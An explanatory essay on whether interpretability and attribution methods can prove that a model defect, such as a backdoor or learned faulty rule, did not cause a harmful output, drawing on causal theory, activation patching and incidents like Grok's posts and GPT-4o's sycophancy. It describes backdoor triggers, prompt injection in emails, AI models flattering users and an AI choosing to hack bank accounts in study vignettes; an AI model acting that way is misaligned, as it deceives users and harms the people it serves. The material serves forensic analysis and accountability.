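# Can Interpretability and Attribution Methods Prove That a Model Defect Did Not Cause an Output?

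## The claim that a defect did not cause an output

A negative causal claim is the claim that a named defect in an artificial intelligence model did not cause a particular output. Developers make such claims after their systems do harm, and insurers, investigators and courts then have to judge them, because the answer affects who must repair the system and who must pay. The usual alternative explanations are the prompt, the software around the model, and chance. Two kinds of methods might help to identify the cause. Interpretability methods inspect or alter the numbers a model computes, and attribution methods estimate how much particular inputs or training examples contributed to an output. Researchers developed both mainly to find causes, which is easier than ruling them out.

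Companies have already made such claims in public. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic remarks on the social network X and called itself "MechaHitler". Wccftech reported that xAI blamed a code update upstream of the bot and described the update as "independent of the underlying language model". Two months later Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, attributed a spell of poor answers to "infrastructure bugs alone" (quoted in InfoQ, 2025). When users of its programming tool Claude Code complained in spring 2026, Anthropic traced the trouble to three product changes, and its *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* ruled out the layer that runs the model. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reported that the model's weights were also unaffected. Later that year Anthropic made another such claim,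 about Claude models that had broken into outside systems, and withdrew it within six weeks.

### How a language model produces its output

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. The numerical strengths of these connections are the model's weights, which developers set by training. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the stages of this process. During pre-training, developers run billions or trillions of examples through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights a little when the network's prediction is wrong. During post-training, they refine the model with further examples of the behaviour they want or with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Because nobody writes the resulting behaviour down as rules, an engineer can't remove a wrong rule the model has learned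 by deleting a line of code.

To answer a prompt, software first cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and converts each into a list of numbers. Each layer of the model transforms these numbers and passes the results, called activations, to the next layer. The last layer produces a probability for each possible next token. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. A setting called the temperature controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens, and a number called the seed fixes the sequence of random draws. The same model can therefore answer a question correctly with one seed and incorrectly with another. Many current models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act.

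People seldom use a model on its own. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that connects several models to a chat window, content processing and web access. The software that lets a model act as an agent is called a harness. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses "harness" and "scaffold" interchangeably for the system that processes inputs, manages the model's calls to outside tools and returns results. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* uses "scaffolding" for the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the tool descriptions and the output format, and "harness" for the loop that calls the model and determines when to stop. Anthropic's broader usage suits an investigator, who has to separate the weights from everything outside them.

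The serving software that runs the weights on chips, beneath the harness, can also fail. The 2025 Anthropic bugs were in this software. According to InfoQ, a routing error affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour, and a compiler bug disrupted the step that picks out the most likely tokens for Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

### Three meanings of "defect"

People use "defect" for a specific fault in the weights, for a general tendency to behave badly, and for a legal category.

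A specific fault may be a backdoor, which someone plants so that the model misbehaves when a trigger appears in the input, or a wrong rule that the model has learned from its data. A tendency is more diffuse. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI tentatively explained that several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, might have combined to cause the problem. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) uses this explanation as an example. An investigator can at least imagine removing a backdoor and running the model again, but it is much less clear what it would mean to remove flattery and leave the rest of the model unchanged.

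Deliberate and incidental defects are both properties of the trained model, and "defect" without an adjective refers to either. A maker who shows that no one tampered with the model has therefore not shown that it was free of defects. *FALC* (Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues, 2026), a study of the evidence that AI systems leave behind, concludes that investigators can rarely determine from a model's behaviour alone whether a property was deliberate or incidental.

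Under the European Union's Product Liability Directive, a model can be legally defective even if it works exactly as its makers built it. The European Commission explains that producers are liable for defective products under the directive even when they are not at fault.

Two causal links connect a defect to an injury, one from the defect to the output and one from the output to the injury. The European Union's proposed AI Liability Directive, which never became law, made a similar distinction, although its chain began with a person's breach of duty, which need not involve any defect in the weights. Under Article 4, as it appears in a paper of the Council of the EU (2024), courts could have presumed the link between the defendant's fault and the system's output if certain conditions held. The claimant would still have had to prove that the output caused the damage, as the law firm Mason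 Hayes & Curran noted. Interpretability and attribution methods bear only on the link from defect to output. If a nurse ignores a chatbot's correct advice and harms a patient, studying the model's activations will not help explain the injury.

### The rival causes

Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, list the causes that an investigator should consider. Most are attacks: poisoned training data, backdoors, prompt injection, poisoning of the document store from which a system retrieves text, jailbreaks, and the substitution of one model for another. The list also includes model drift and, as a null hypothesis, "benign but harmful" behaviour, in which a model that functions faithfully produces a harmful output without being attacked. It has no separate entry for errors and changes in the surrounding software, which xAI blamed for Grok's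 posts and Anthropic blamed for Claude's poor answers in 2025 and in spring 2026. These can fit under scaffolding in the account by Ezell and colleagues. The table combines the two accounts.

| Possible cause | What happened | Where it lies |
|---|---|---|
| Bad training data | Wrong, unrepresentative or poisoned examples taught the model a wrong rule or a harmful tendency | The weights (a defect) |
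| Backdoor | Someone planted a hidden response to a trigger | The weights (a defect) |
| Prompt injection | An email, web page or document contained instructions that diverted the model | The input |
| Misuse | A user set out to obtain the harmful output | The input |
| Harness or serving error | A prompt template, setting, filter, tool or routing rule failed, or a change to one of them made answers worse | The surrounding software |
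| Ordinary behaviour, no attack | A model working normally gave a harmful answer | No distinct fault |

Ezell and colleagues instead sort causes into three groups. System factors are development choices, such as training data, learning methods, the system prompt and the scaffolding. Contextual factors are the task, the tools and the information that the agent received on a particular occasion. Cognitive errors are failures of observation, understanding, decision-making or execution, though the term does not imply a human-like mind. Two of these categories can mislead anyone looking for a defect. System factors include both the weights and the harness, so finding one does not show how much the model contributed. A cognitive error is the last step before the incident and is itself the product of system and contextual factors, so reporting that an agent misunderstood a request describes the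 failure without yet explaining it.

More than one row of the table can apply to the same incident. EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. In Ezell and colleagues' analysis, the causes included both the attacker's email and scaffolding that failed to filter it. The model also contributed, either by failing to distinguish the hidden commands from trusted requests or by identifying them as malicious and complying anyway. Public information does not show which of these happened.

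*Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, an article in The Decoder, reports xAI's explanation that an outdated instruction in the system prompt led Grok to mirror the tone of posts on X, even when they were extremist. This is good evidence that the instruction mattered but weak evidence that nothing in the weights did, since another model might have refused to mirror extremists whatever its instructions. A developer that has found one cause still has to test separately whether the alleged defect contributed.

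### Who can test the claim

How well an investigator can test the claim that a defect did not cause an output depends on their access to the model. Dehghantanha and Homayoun divide an investigation into collection, preservation, analysis and reporting, and show how each phase changes with the level of access. An investigator with white-box access, typically the developer, has the weights, the training data and the training pipeline. A company that deploys someone else's model has grey-box access, which includes prompts, logs and records of tool calls. A regulator often starts with black-box access and sees only inputs and outputs.

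Dehghantanha and Homayoun's running example is an invented financial assistant that steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The developer links the behaviour to poisoned fine-tuning examples, and the researchers rate that finding as high confidence. The firm that deployed the assistant finds that a suspect entry in its document store does not reproduce the behaviour by itself. This null result, meaning that the suspected cause made no measurable difference in the test, contributes to a finding of medium confidence. The regulator cannot tell whether the fault is in the model or in its input. Even for the developer, the researchers treat training-data attribution and activation analysis as indicators rather than proof of causality, because in large models these techniques are often approximate, sensitive to assumptions and hard to reproduce independently.

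They also rank evidence by how quickly it disappears. Activations go first, since the chip may overwrite them within a single request, and training data lasts longest. An interpretability test after an incident will therefore nearly always use activations recomputed in a re-run. The developer usually holds the durable evidence and also has the most to gain from a finding that the model was sound.

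Staeves and colleagues are even more sceptical. They write that nobody has yet evaluated explainability methods for their forensic value, and that the results come with unquantified uncertainty that makes them difficult to defend in court. They advise investigators to begin with audit results, version histories and other ordinary documents, and often to examine the model itself only as a last resort. They applied their catalogue of evidence to the US inquiry into the 2018 crash of an Uber self-driving test car, where most of the 30 AI-related items on file were policies, procedures and documentation.

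### Four strengths of claim

In a hypothetical case, a hospital uses a chatbot to suggest doses. A nurse asks for a single dose of paracetamol for a child whose record gives the weight as 22 lb, about 10 kg. At 15 mg per kilogram, the right answer is 150 mg. The chatbot answers 330 mg, which would be right for a child of 22 kg. The hospital suspects that the model has learned a faulty rule and treats every body weight as kilograms. The maker denies that this rule caused the answer. That denial could mean any of four claims that sound alike.

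- No evidence found: engineers looked for signs of the rule and saw none. This can be true even if they hardly looked.
- Not shown: the hospital has some evidence, perhaps a few similar slips, but too little to meet the standard of proof. The maker may win the case on this ground although the rule did cause the answer.
- Improbable: the evidence puts the probability that the rule caused the answer below some stated figure.
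- Excluded: on stated assumptions, the evidence is incompatible with the rule having played any part. A log might prove that the harness took the 330 mg from a faulty dose table and never called the model.

"No evidence found" and "not shown" describe the state of an inquiry, while "improbable" and "excluded" are claims about the event. A null result does not automatically justify either claim, and a maker who does not know how often the test misses a real cause has no basis for "improbable". Suppose the maker starts from a 30% probability that the rule was the cause, and the test always comes out null when the rule was not the cause. If the test also comes out null in 20% of the cases in which the rule was the cause, a null result lowers the probability to 0.3 × 0.2 / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7), or about 8%. If it comes out null in 90% of those cases, the probability falls only to about 28%.

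### Five conditions on a null result

A null result supports the claim that the defect was not a cause when five conditions hold. Each condition rules out one way a test can come out null even though the defect was a cause. If any condition fails, the maker can claim only that it found no evidence that the defect was a cause.

1. The defect is specified well enough to remove. "The model is unreliable about doses" names nothing that an engineer could take out. "The model takes weights in pounds to be in kilograms" comes closer, provided that someone can locate the rule in the weights or trace it to particular training examples. A null result for this rule also leaves every other defect untested, including ones that nobody has thought of.

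2. The intervention removes the defect and little else. Suppose engineers switch off a group of units that carries the rule along with much of the model's arithmetic. The damaged model may then copy a figure from elsewhere in the prompt, and 330 mg may come back for a reason that had no part in the original event. Removing too little is just as misleading. Extra training on weights in pounds might correct the wording used in the test and leave the rule in force for the wording the nurse used.

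3. Nothing takes over the defect's role. Other components sometimes make up for one that engineers have switched off, which researchers call self-repair. The input can also contain a second sufficient cause. If the chatbot had retrieved a leaflet that wrongly gave 330 mg as the dose for a child of 22 lb, the answer would stay the same without the rule, even though the rule alone would have been enough to produce it. This is overdetermination.

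4. The measurement would show an effect of the size that matters. Because outputs vary between runs, Anthropic advises developers to run several trials of each task and notes that smaller effects may need larger tests. If the chatbot gives the wrong dose in 2% of runs, 50 runs will contain no wrong dose at all about 36% of the time, even if nobody has removed anything. If the rule raises the rate of wrong doses from 1% to 2%, the maker needs roughly 2,300 runs with the rule and 2,300 without it for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Large developers run into this problem too: in spring 2026 Anthropic's own evaluations did not at first reproduce the decline that Claude Code users were reporting.

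5. The tested model, input and random draws match the event. The maker may test a newer version of the model, or type "22 lb" where the hospital's form had dropped the unit and sent only "22". Ezell and colleagues want incident reports to record the exact model and system version, the temperature and the seed. Dehghantanha and Homayoun add the retrieved documents, the state of the tools, the routing of requests and any updates by the provider. They call for "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped record that ties an observed behaviour to the model, configuration and retrieved material that produced it. Without such a record an outside investigator usually cannot confirm that the model on the test bench is the one that answered the nurse.

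## What "caused" means for a single output

Lawyers usually begin with the but-for test, under which A caused B if B would not have happened without A. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008) calls it perhaps the most widely used test of causation in tort cases, in which courts decide who must pay for an injury. In the hospital example, the faulty rule about pounds caused the 330 mg answer if the same model without the rule would have given the nurse a different figure.

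*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) separates general claims, such as "smoking causes lung cancer", from claims about particular events, such as that faulty brakes caused a certain accident. A maker's denial that a defect caused an output is a claim about a particular event. It can be true even if the rule often produces wrong doses, and a low rate of wrong doses in tests does not prove it.

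The but-for test also depends on what counts as the same output. If the exact wording has to match, nearly every property of the model passes the test, because almost any change to the weights will alter a long answer. If any overdose counts as the same output, many changes to the weights will make no difference. The sensible choice is to compare the feature that did the harm, which here is the figure of 330 mg.

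### Two causes, each of them enough

Suppose a company uses a model to process invoices that arrive by email. Someone has planted a backdoor that makes the model write "Payment approved" whenever an email contains a certain phrase. An email arrives with both the phrase and a hostile instruction to approve the payment, which the model would have followed even without the backdoor. The model writes "Payment approved" and the company pays a fraudulent invoice.

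Either the backdoor or the instruction alone would have produced the text, so neither passes the but-for test, although removing both would have stopped the payment. This is overdetermination, as with the misleading leaflet in the hospital example. The developer and the sender of the email can each truthfully say the text would have appeared anyway, and if that were a complete defence, nobody would have caused the fraud.

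In a related pattern, preemption, one cause produces the outcome and stops the other from operating. In Halpern's example, two children, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Billy's aim was also perfect, so the bottle would have shattered without her throw, yet most people would say that Suzy broke it. *Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl, 2008) repeats a legal version in which two fires advance on a house and one burns it down before the other arrives. Many juries would call the fire that arrived first the cause. The invoice case would be preemption if the trigger phrase made the model ignore the rest of the email, so that the instruction had no influence.

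Both patterns matter inside a network too. Mueller (2024) argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that researchers who switch off one component at a time will systematically overlook redundant causes. Mueller counts backup components in language models as cases of preemption, but concedes that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination inside a large model. Components that push towards the same output often have additive effects, so researchers can still measure each one's effect. Mueller's concession doesn't cover a backdoor that coincides with a hostile email, and an attacker has a reason to use both to make sure of the payment.

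### Halpern and Pearl's actual causes

Halpern and Pearl published a definition of "actual cause" in 2001 meant to handle such cases. They revised it in 2005, and Halpern changed it again in 2015. The definition starts from a set of equations that give the value of each variable in terms of the others. In the invoice case, B is 1 if the backdoor is in the weights, H is 1 if the email contains the hostile instruction, and T is 1 if the text appears. The simplest equation is T = B or H.

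Under the 2015 version, an event is an actual cause of an outcome if three conditions hold.

1. The event and the outcome both happened.
2. There is some set of other variables, possibly empty, such that the outcome disappears if an investigator freezes those variables at the values they really had and then changes the event.
3. The event contains nothing superfluous, meaning that no smaller part of it meets the first two conditions.

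If the set is empty, the second condition is the but-for test, so any single factor that is a but-for cause is also an actual cause. Freezing changes the result in cases of preemption. Suppose the backdoor acts first and blocks the instruction. The investigator adds a variable for "the instruction produced the text", which was 0 in the real event, and freezes it at 0. If the backdoor is then removed, nothing produces the text, so the backdoor was an actual cause. By the same procedure, the instruction was not an actual cause, because the backdoor produces the text whatever the investigator does to the email.

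The result is different for overdetermination. With T = B or H, holding H at its actual value of 1 keeps the text in place when B changes, so the backdoor alone is not a cause. The backdoor and the instruction together are a cause, and Halpern calls each of them part of a cause. Within limits, the 2001 and 2005 versions also let the investigator set other variables to values they did not have. The investigator can then suppose that the email contained no instruction, which makes the backdoor a cause by itself.

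| What happened in the invoice case | Backdoor: but-for test | Backdoor: 2001 and 2005 definitions | Backdoor: 2015 definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text needed both the backdoor and the instruction | Cause | Cause | Cause |
| Both acted, and each was enough | Not a cause | Cause | Part of a cause |
| The backdoor acted first and blocked the instruction | Not a cause | Cause | Cause |
| The instruction acted first and blocked the backdoor | Not a cause | Not a cause | Not a cause |

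A defect that was active but redundant therefore still counts as a cause, while one that never took effect does not. The but-for test gives the same answer in both cases. To tell them apart, an investigator has to know what happened inside the model during the run, and that information is the most useful thing interpretability methods could provide.

The verdict also depends on which variables the investigator includes. Halpern shows this with a forest fire that lightning and a dropped match would each have started. In the invoice case, the maker's expert might add a variable for "the backdoor acted without any instruction" and write that the text appears if the instruction is present or the backdoor acts alone. The predicted text stays the same for every combination of B and H. But the new variable was 0 in the real event, and if the investigator holds it at 0, removing the instruction removes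 the text. The instruction is now a full cause, and the backdoor is not even part of one. Halpern considers this a feature, because the variables express which details of the event matter to the person asking. Halpern and Pearl add that informal and legal arguments about causes are often disputes over the right model of events. A maker who presents such an analysis should therefore have to defend the choice of variables as well as the result. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (Dyrkolbotn, 2017) objects to the definition itself, arguing that the two main theories in this tradition break a principle that any account of preemption and overdetermination should satisfy.

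Some researchers grade causes instead of giving a yes or no. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for preserving evidence about AI agents, explains the usual measure, the degree of responsibility. It is 1/(1 + k), where k is the smallest number of other variables an investigator would have to change before the outcome depended on the cause. *From Concepts to Actual Causes* (2026), a study of robot failures, calculates that a cause with no backup scores 1, one with a single backup scores 1/2, and one with ten backups scores 1/11. The redundant backdoor would score 1/2. That score might support an argument for paying less, but not an argument that the backdoor played no part in the output.

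Under this definition, disproving a cause is harder than proving one. An investigator can prove that the backdoor was a cause by finding one set of variables that works. To prove that it was not, the investigator must show that no set works, and the number of possible sets doubles with every variable added. According to *HANSARD*, the problem is NP-complete even for a single suspected variable, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. *AUDITA* (2026), a system that traces harmful outcomes among AI agents, re-runs each suspected cause and reports only those that pass, so it typically errs by missing a cause rather than by accusing someone wrongly. If it finds no cause for a participant, it gives that participant a score of zero and a note of exoneration, which would be wrong if it had missed a cause.

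### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sorts causal questions into three levels. Association questions are about what occurs together, such as whether wrong doses tend to occur when certain activations are high. Intervention questions are about what happens when someone changes something, such as how often the chatbot gives wrong doses if engineers remove the rule. Counterfactual questions are about how a past event would have gone if something had been different, such as whether the nurse who received 330 mg from the model with the rule would have received it without the rule. Pearl places the but-for test at the counterfactual level and argues that even controlled experiments cannot answer such questions by themselves, because nobody can observe how a patient who has had a drug would have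 fared without it.

*WorldKernel* (2026) describes two imaginary populations. In each, an outcome occurs in 50% of untreated cases and 70% of treated ones, so a randomised experiment would give the same results in both. The probability of necessity, however, differs between them. This is the probability that, in a treated case where the outcome occurred, it would not have occurred without the treatment. It is 0.286 in the population where the treatment never prevents the outcome, and 0.5 in the one where a case's outcome with treatment is statistically independent of its outcome without it.

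Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) apply Pearl's levels to interpretability research in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. In activation patching, researchers replace an activation in one run with the activation from another and measure how the output changes. Joshi and colleagues place this method at the level of intervention. In one of their examples, a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". Researchers might ask what it would have written if its fifth layer had held the activation from "The Colosseum is in". Pearl's procedure for answering this has three steps: infer any hidden factors that shaped the original run, make the change, and compute the result with those factors held constant. Patching carries out the second step, but Joshi and colleagues argue it lacks the causal model needed for the other two.

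This seems too strict for some runs. Mueller pointed out in 2024 that a neural network is a complete causal graph in which researchers can read and set every value. If the software always picks the most likely token, and investigators have the exact weights and input, there are no hidden factors left to infer, so changing an activation in a re-run shows what the original run would have produced with that change. Joshi and colleagues themselves say it is an open problem when patching and counterfactuals coincide.

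In most incidents, two gaps remain. The first is the random draws, which the investigator has to recover or hold constant. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to infer them from the text. The second is that a defect is not an activation, so claiming that the output would have been the same without the backdoor means comparing the real model with one that perhaps nobody ever trained. Someone has to specify what that model would have been like.

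The best-known mismatch between evidence and claim that Joshi and colleagues describe is inferring necessity from sufficiency. If researchers insert a set of activations and the output changes, those activations are enough to shift it, on average, for the prompts they tried. The output might still have been the same without them, since other pathways may lead to it. Suppose engineers copy the activations that carry the faulty rule into a run that had correctly answered 150 mg, and the answer becomes 330 mg. They have shown that the rule can produce the error, but the nurse's answer might still have come from a wrong leaflet that the chatbot had retrieved. If the test fails to produce the error, the rule could still have caused the nurse's answer, because it might need something else to be present.

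Joshi and colleagues endorse adding the opposite test to get closer to showing necessity. Researchers damage the activations in a run that shows the behaviour and see whether the behaviour stops. A maker who denies causation needs this test, although self-repair can make its result misleading. Published papers are often unclear about the difference. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that readers could take roughly half of them as stronger than the method supported.

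Makers can also fairly point out that evidence that a defect was active and affected a later step does not prove that the output depended on it. Mueller retells a philosophers' example in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker survived because of ducking, and ducked because of the boulder, but would also have survived if there had been no boulder. Similarly, a faulty rule might produce an absurd dose partway through a computation and trigger a check that restores the right answer.

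### What rates can tell about one output

Experiments on models mostly yield rates, so it matters how much rates imply about a single output. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, a paper that dates from 2000, worked out the limits. Suppose engineers have two versions of a model that differ only in the defect, and assign test cases to them at random. Let p1 be the rate of the harmful output with the defect and p0 the rate without it. Then:

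max(0, (p1 − p0)/p1) ≤ probability of necessity ≤ min(1, (1 − p0)/p1)

Each test case, meaning a prompt together with its random draws, is one of four types: the output occurs with or without the defect, only with it, only without it, or never. The probability of necessity is the share of "only with" cases among all cases that produce the output when the defect is present. Cases that produce it either way make up at most p0 of the total, so "only with" cases make up at least p1 − p0, which gives the lower bound. "Only with" cases are also limited to those where the output doesn't occur without the defect, so they make up at most 1 − p0 of the total, which gives the upper bound.

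Suppose both rates are 2%. The lower bound is then 0, and the upper bound is 1 because 0.98/0.02 is above 1. In 1,000 cases, 20 would produce the output with the defect and 20 without it. These may be the same 20, so that the defect made no difference to any of them, or they may be 20 different cases, so that the defect caused every harmful output the defective model produced and prevented another 20. Equal rates therefore don't show whether the defect caused this particular output.

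If both rates are 90%, the lower bound is still 0 but the upper bound is 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. Out of 1,000 cases, only 100 would fail to produce the output without the defect, so at most 100 of the 900 harmful outputs depended on it, and the defect was probably not necessary for any given one. When the two rates are equal, the upper bound is below one half only if they exceed two thirds.

Most harmful outputs are rare across all of a model's uses, as in the 2% case. A maker can get narrower bounds by measuring the rates on the prompt from the incident. The email with the hostile instruction might well produce "Payment approved" 90% of the time with or without the backdoor. Running each case on both versions with the same random seed can narrow the bounds further. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) shows that partial knowledge of the causal structure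 can also narrow them.

A low upper bound on the probability of necessity doesn't rule out that the defect played a part. In the overdetermined invoice case, that probability is 0, yet the backdoor is part of a cause under Halpern's definition. Halpern and Pearl describe necessary causation as related to, but different from, actual causation. In the terms of the maker's four possible claims, such rates can show that the output probably didn't need the defect, but they can't exclude the defect.

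The incident must also resemble the test cases. Tian and Pearl illustrate this with an invented lawsuit over a drug. In a randomised trial, 16 of 1,000 patients die with the drug and 14 of 1,000 without it, which suggests a probability of necessity of 0.125. Among patients who chose for themselves, 2 of 1,000 users and 28 of 1,000 non-users died. The trial implies that 1.4% of these 2,000 people, or 28, would have died without the drug. The 28 non-users who died account for all of them, so neither of the two users who died would have died without the drug, and the true probability is 1. A model's maker could make the same mistake by testing on randomly chosen prompts when the incident came from users who encounter the defect in unusual circumstances. Records like those in the lawsuit might reveal the mistake, but the maker would need logs from a version without the defect.

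### Assuming that the defect never prevents the output

The bounds reduce to a single number under monotonicity, the assumption that the defect never prevents the output. There are then no "only without" cases, so the cases that produce the output either way make up p0, the "only with" cases make up p1 − p0, and the probability of necessity is (p1 − p0)/p1. This probability exceeds one half exactly when the defect more than doubles the output's rate, which is the reasoning behind the doubling-of-risk rule in tort.

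The assumption helps a maker a great deal. With both rates at 2%, it narrows the probability of necessity from anywhere between 0 and 1 to exactly 0, without any new data. But the rates must be equal, not just too close for the test to separate. In the earlier example, where the rule raised the rate of wrong doses from 1% to 2%, the probability of necessity is one half, even though a small test would probably miss the change.

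Monotonicity is reasonable for a backdoor that only writes a fixed text when a trigger appears, but much less reasonable for a learned rule or a general tendency. Suppose a clerk enters "22 lb" for a child who weighs 22 kg. A sound model would answer 150 mg, which is too little. The chatbot with the faulty rule answers 330 mg, which happens to be right, so the rule has prevented a wrong dose. Similarly, a model that flatters its users also agrees with them when they are correct, and so avoids some errors that a more independent model would make.

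Random sampling also makes it harder to justify monotonicity, the assumption that the defect never prevents the output. A change to the weights can shift the probabilities of many tokens at once, so removing the defect can make the same random draws start or stop producing the output. If the output is more common without the defect than with it, the assumption is false, but passing this check does not confirm it. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a study of failures in models that handle images as well as text, does not assume monotonicity and reports only a lower bound on the probability of necessity. A lower bound can support a claim that the defect caused the output, but a maker who disputes that claim needs an upper bound.

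### How people judge the same question

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) asked people in the UK and the US to read short stories in which a user and an AI system contribute to the hacking of bank accounts. Participants rated how much of a cause each was, from 0 to 100. They also rated how likely the losses would have been without each one's contribution, which amounts to a but-for question.

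When the user ordered the AI to hack the accounts, participants rated the user as more of a cause than the AI (82 versus 62 on average), although they thought the losses about equally unlikely without either one (but-for ratings of 24 and 22, with no significant difference). When the user asked only for money and the AI chose to hack, the AI scored 80 and the user 51, and participants also thought the losses less likely without the AI than without the user. Ordinary judgment therefore partly follows the but-for test. Carro and Lagnado explain the rest mainly by intention and by how freely each party seemed to act. Neither factor appears in Halpern and Pearl's conditions or in Tian and Pearl's bounds.

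In another experiment, they divided the AI into a language model that planned the steps and a software tool that carried them out. When the AI chose to hack, participants rated the tool as more causal than the model (78 versus 69), although their but-for ratings did not differ significantly. If a maker blames the software around the model, people might be receptive for reasons unrelated to whether the model was necessary.

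None of the stories included a redundant cause, so the experiments do not show how people would judge the backdoor and the hostile email. They do suggest that people may still disagree about who caused an output even with proof that it would have happened anyway. When Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had skipped security tests, participants rated the developer about as causal as the AI that did the hacking.

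## What it shows when switching off a component changes nothing

To test whether a defect was active during a run, an investigator can alter an activation inside the model and see whether the output changes. A maker can use the same experiment to deny causation. Suppose engineers switch off the part of the network that seems to carry the faulty rule about pounds, and the chatbot still answers 330 mg. The maker concludes that the rule played no part in the answer. Experiments on real networks have shown several ways this conclusion can be wrong.

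### Effects that pass through a component

The experiment is a form of causal mediation analysis, which separates the part of an effect that passes through an intermediate variable, the mediator, from the part that doesn't. For example, a drug may act on a disease directly, but it may also give patients headaches for which they take aspirin. If the aspirin affects the disease too, it is a mediator. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applied this analysis to language models by treating neurons and other internal components as mediators between the prompt and the output.

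Their main example is the prompt "The nurse said that". They measured gender bias in GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019, as the probability of "he" as the next word divided by the probability of "she". The ratio was 3.1% to 22.4%, or about 0.14. When they replaced "nurse" with "man", it rose to 31.5% to 2.4%, or about 13.1. Write y(x, z) for the ratio when the prompt is x and the mediator has the value z, and z(x) for the value the mediator naturally takes under prompt x. Then:

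Total effect = y(man, z(man)) / y(nurse, z(nurse)) − 1

Direct effect = y(man, z(nurse)) / y(nurse, z(nurse)) − 1

Indirect effect = y(nurse, z(man)) / y(nurse, z(nurse)) − 1

The total effect here is 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. To measure the direct effect, researchers change the prompt and hold the mediator fixed. To measure the indirect effect, they keep the prompt the same and change only the mediator, which is close to what the engineers do when they switch off the faulty rule.

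Vig and colleagues found that the direct and indirect effects added up to roughly the total effect, which surprised them because the network is non-linear. If effects always added up, a component with an indirect effect of zero would contribute nothing to the total, and the maker's conclusion would follow. But they also found components that amplified or suppressed one another, so the apparent effect of one depends on what the others are doing.

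### Activation patching step by step

Most language models are transformers. Each layer of a transformer contains attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones, and an MLP, a block of neurons that processes each position separately. Every head and MLP adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. The model uses the final total to compute a raw score, called a logit, for each possible next token. Raising one token's logit by 1 multiplies its odds against any other token by about 2.7.

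Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain the procedure with prompts about landmarks.

1. Clean run: researchers run the model on "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome", and save the activations.
2. Corrupted run: they run it on a prompt that differs in one respect, such as "The Louvre is in", and save those activations too.
3. Swap: they run one of the two prompts again, overwrite a chosen activation with its value from the other run, and let the later layers recompute.
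4. Metric: they measure how far the output has moved, for instance by the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris", and then repeat the swap for other components.

The swap can go in either direction. A restoring patch copies a clean activation into the corrupted run and tests whether that activation is enough to restore the behaviour. A corrupting patch copies a corrupted activation into the clean run and tests whether the behaviour depends on the original. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests are not symmetric, and show why using an example in which two components, A and B, feed a third.

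| How A and B produce the behaviour | Restoring A alone | Corrupting A alone |
|---|---|---|
| Both are needed | No change | The behaviour stops |
| Either is enough | The behaviour returns | No change |
| A plays no part | No change | No change |

A maker who runs only corrupting patches will miss a component with a redundant partner, and one who runs only restoring patches will miss a component that can't work alone. Running both is better, but two null results can still mislead. Suppose the chatbot gives the wrong dose if it either applies a faulty rule to a weight in pounds or retrieves a misleading leaflet, and the nurse's run contained the rule, the weight and the leaflet. Corrupting the rule changes nothing, because the leaflet is enough to produce the wrong dose. Restoring the rule to a run that lacks all three also changes nothing, because there is no weight in pounds to apply it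 to. The rule looks irrelevant in both tests, even though the rule and the weight were together enough to produce the wrong dose.

Ablation replaces an activation without using a matched second prompt. Zero ablation sets a component's output to zero, mean ablation sets it to its average over a dataset, and resample ablation sets it to its value on an unrelated input. Zero ablation is the crudest of the three, since the component may never have output zeros during training. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that zeroing an attention head sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though the head had been increasing that logit.

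Matched prompts are more precise, but patching between them can reveal only components that respond to the difference between the prompts. In the hospital example, engineers might compare the nurse's prompt about a 22 lb child with one about a 30 lb child. If the defective component marks both weights as kilograms, its activation is the same in both runs, and swapping it changes nothing. For the swap to reveal this component, they would need a second prompt on which the model handles the unit correctly.

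### Backup components and self-repair

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", it should continue with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification. In 2022, Wang and colleagues mapped the circuit, or set of components, that together produce this behaviour. Three "name-mover" heads help write the correct name to the output.

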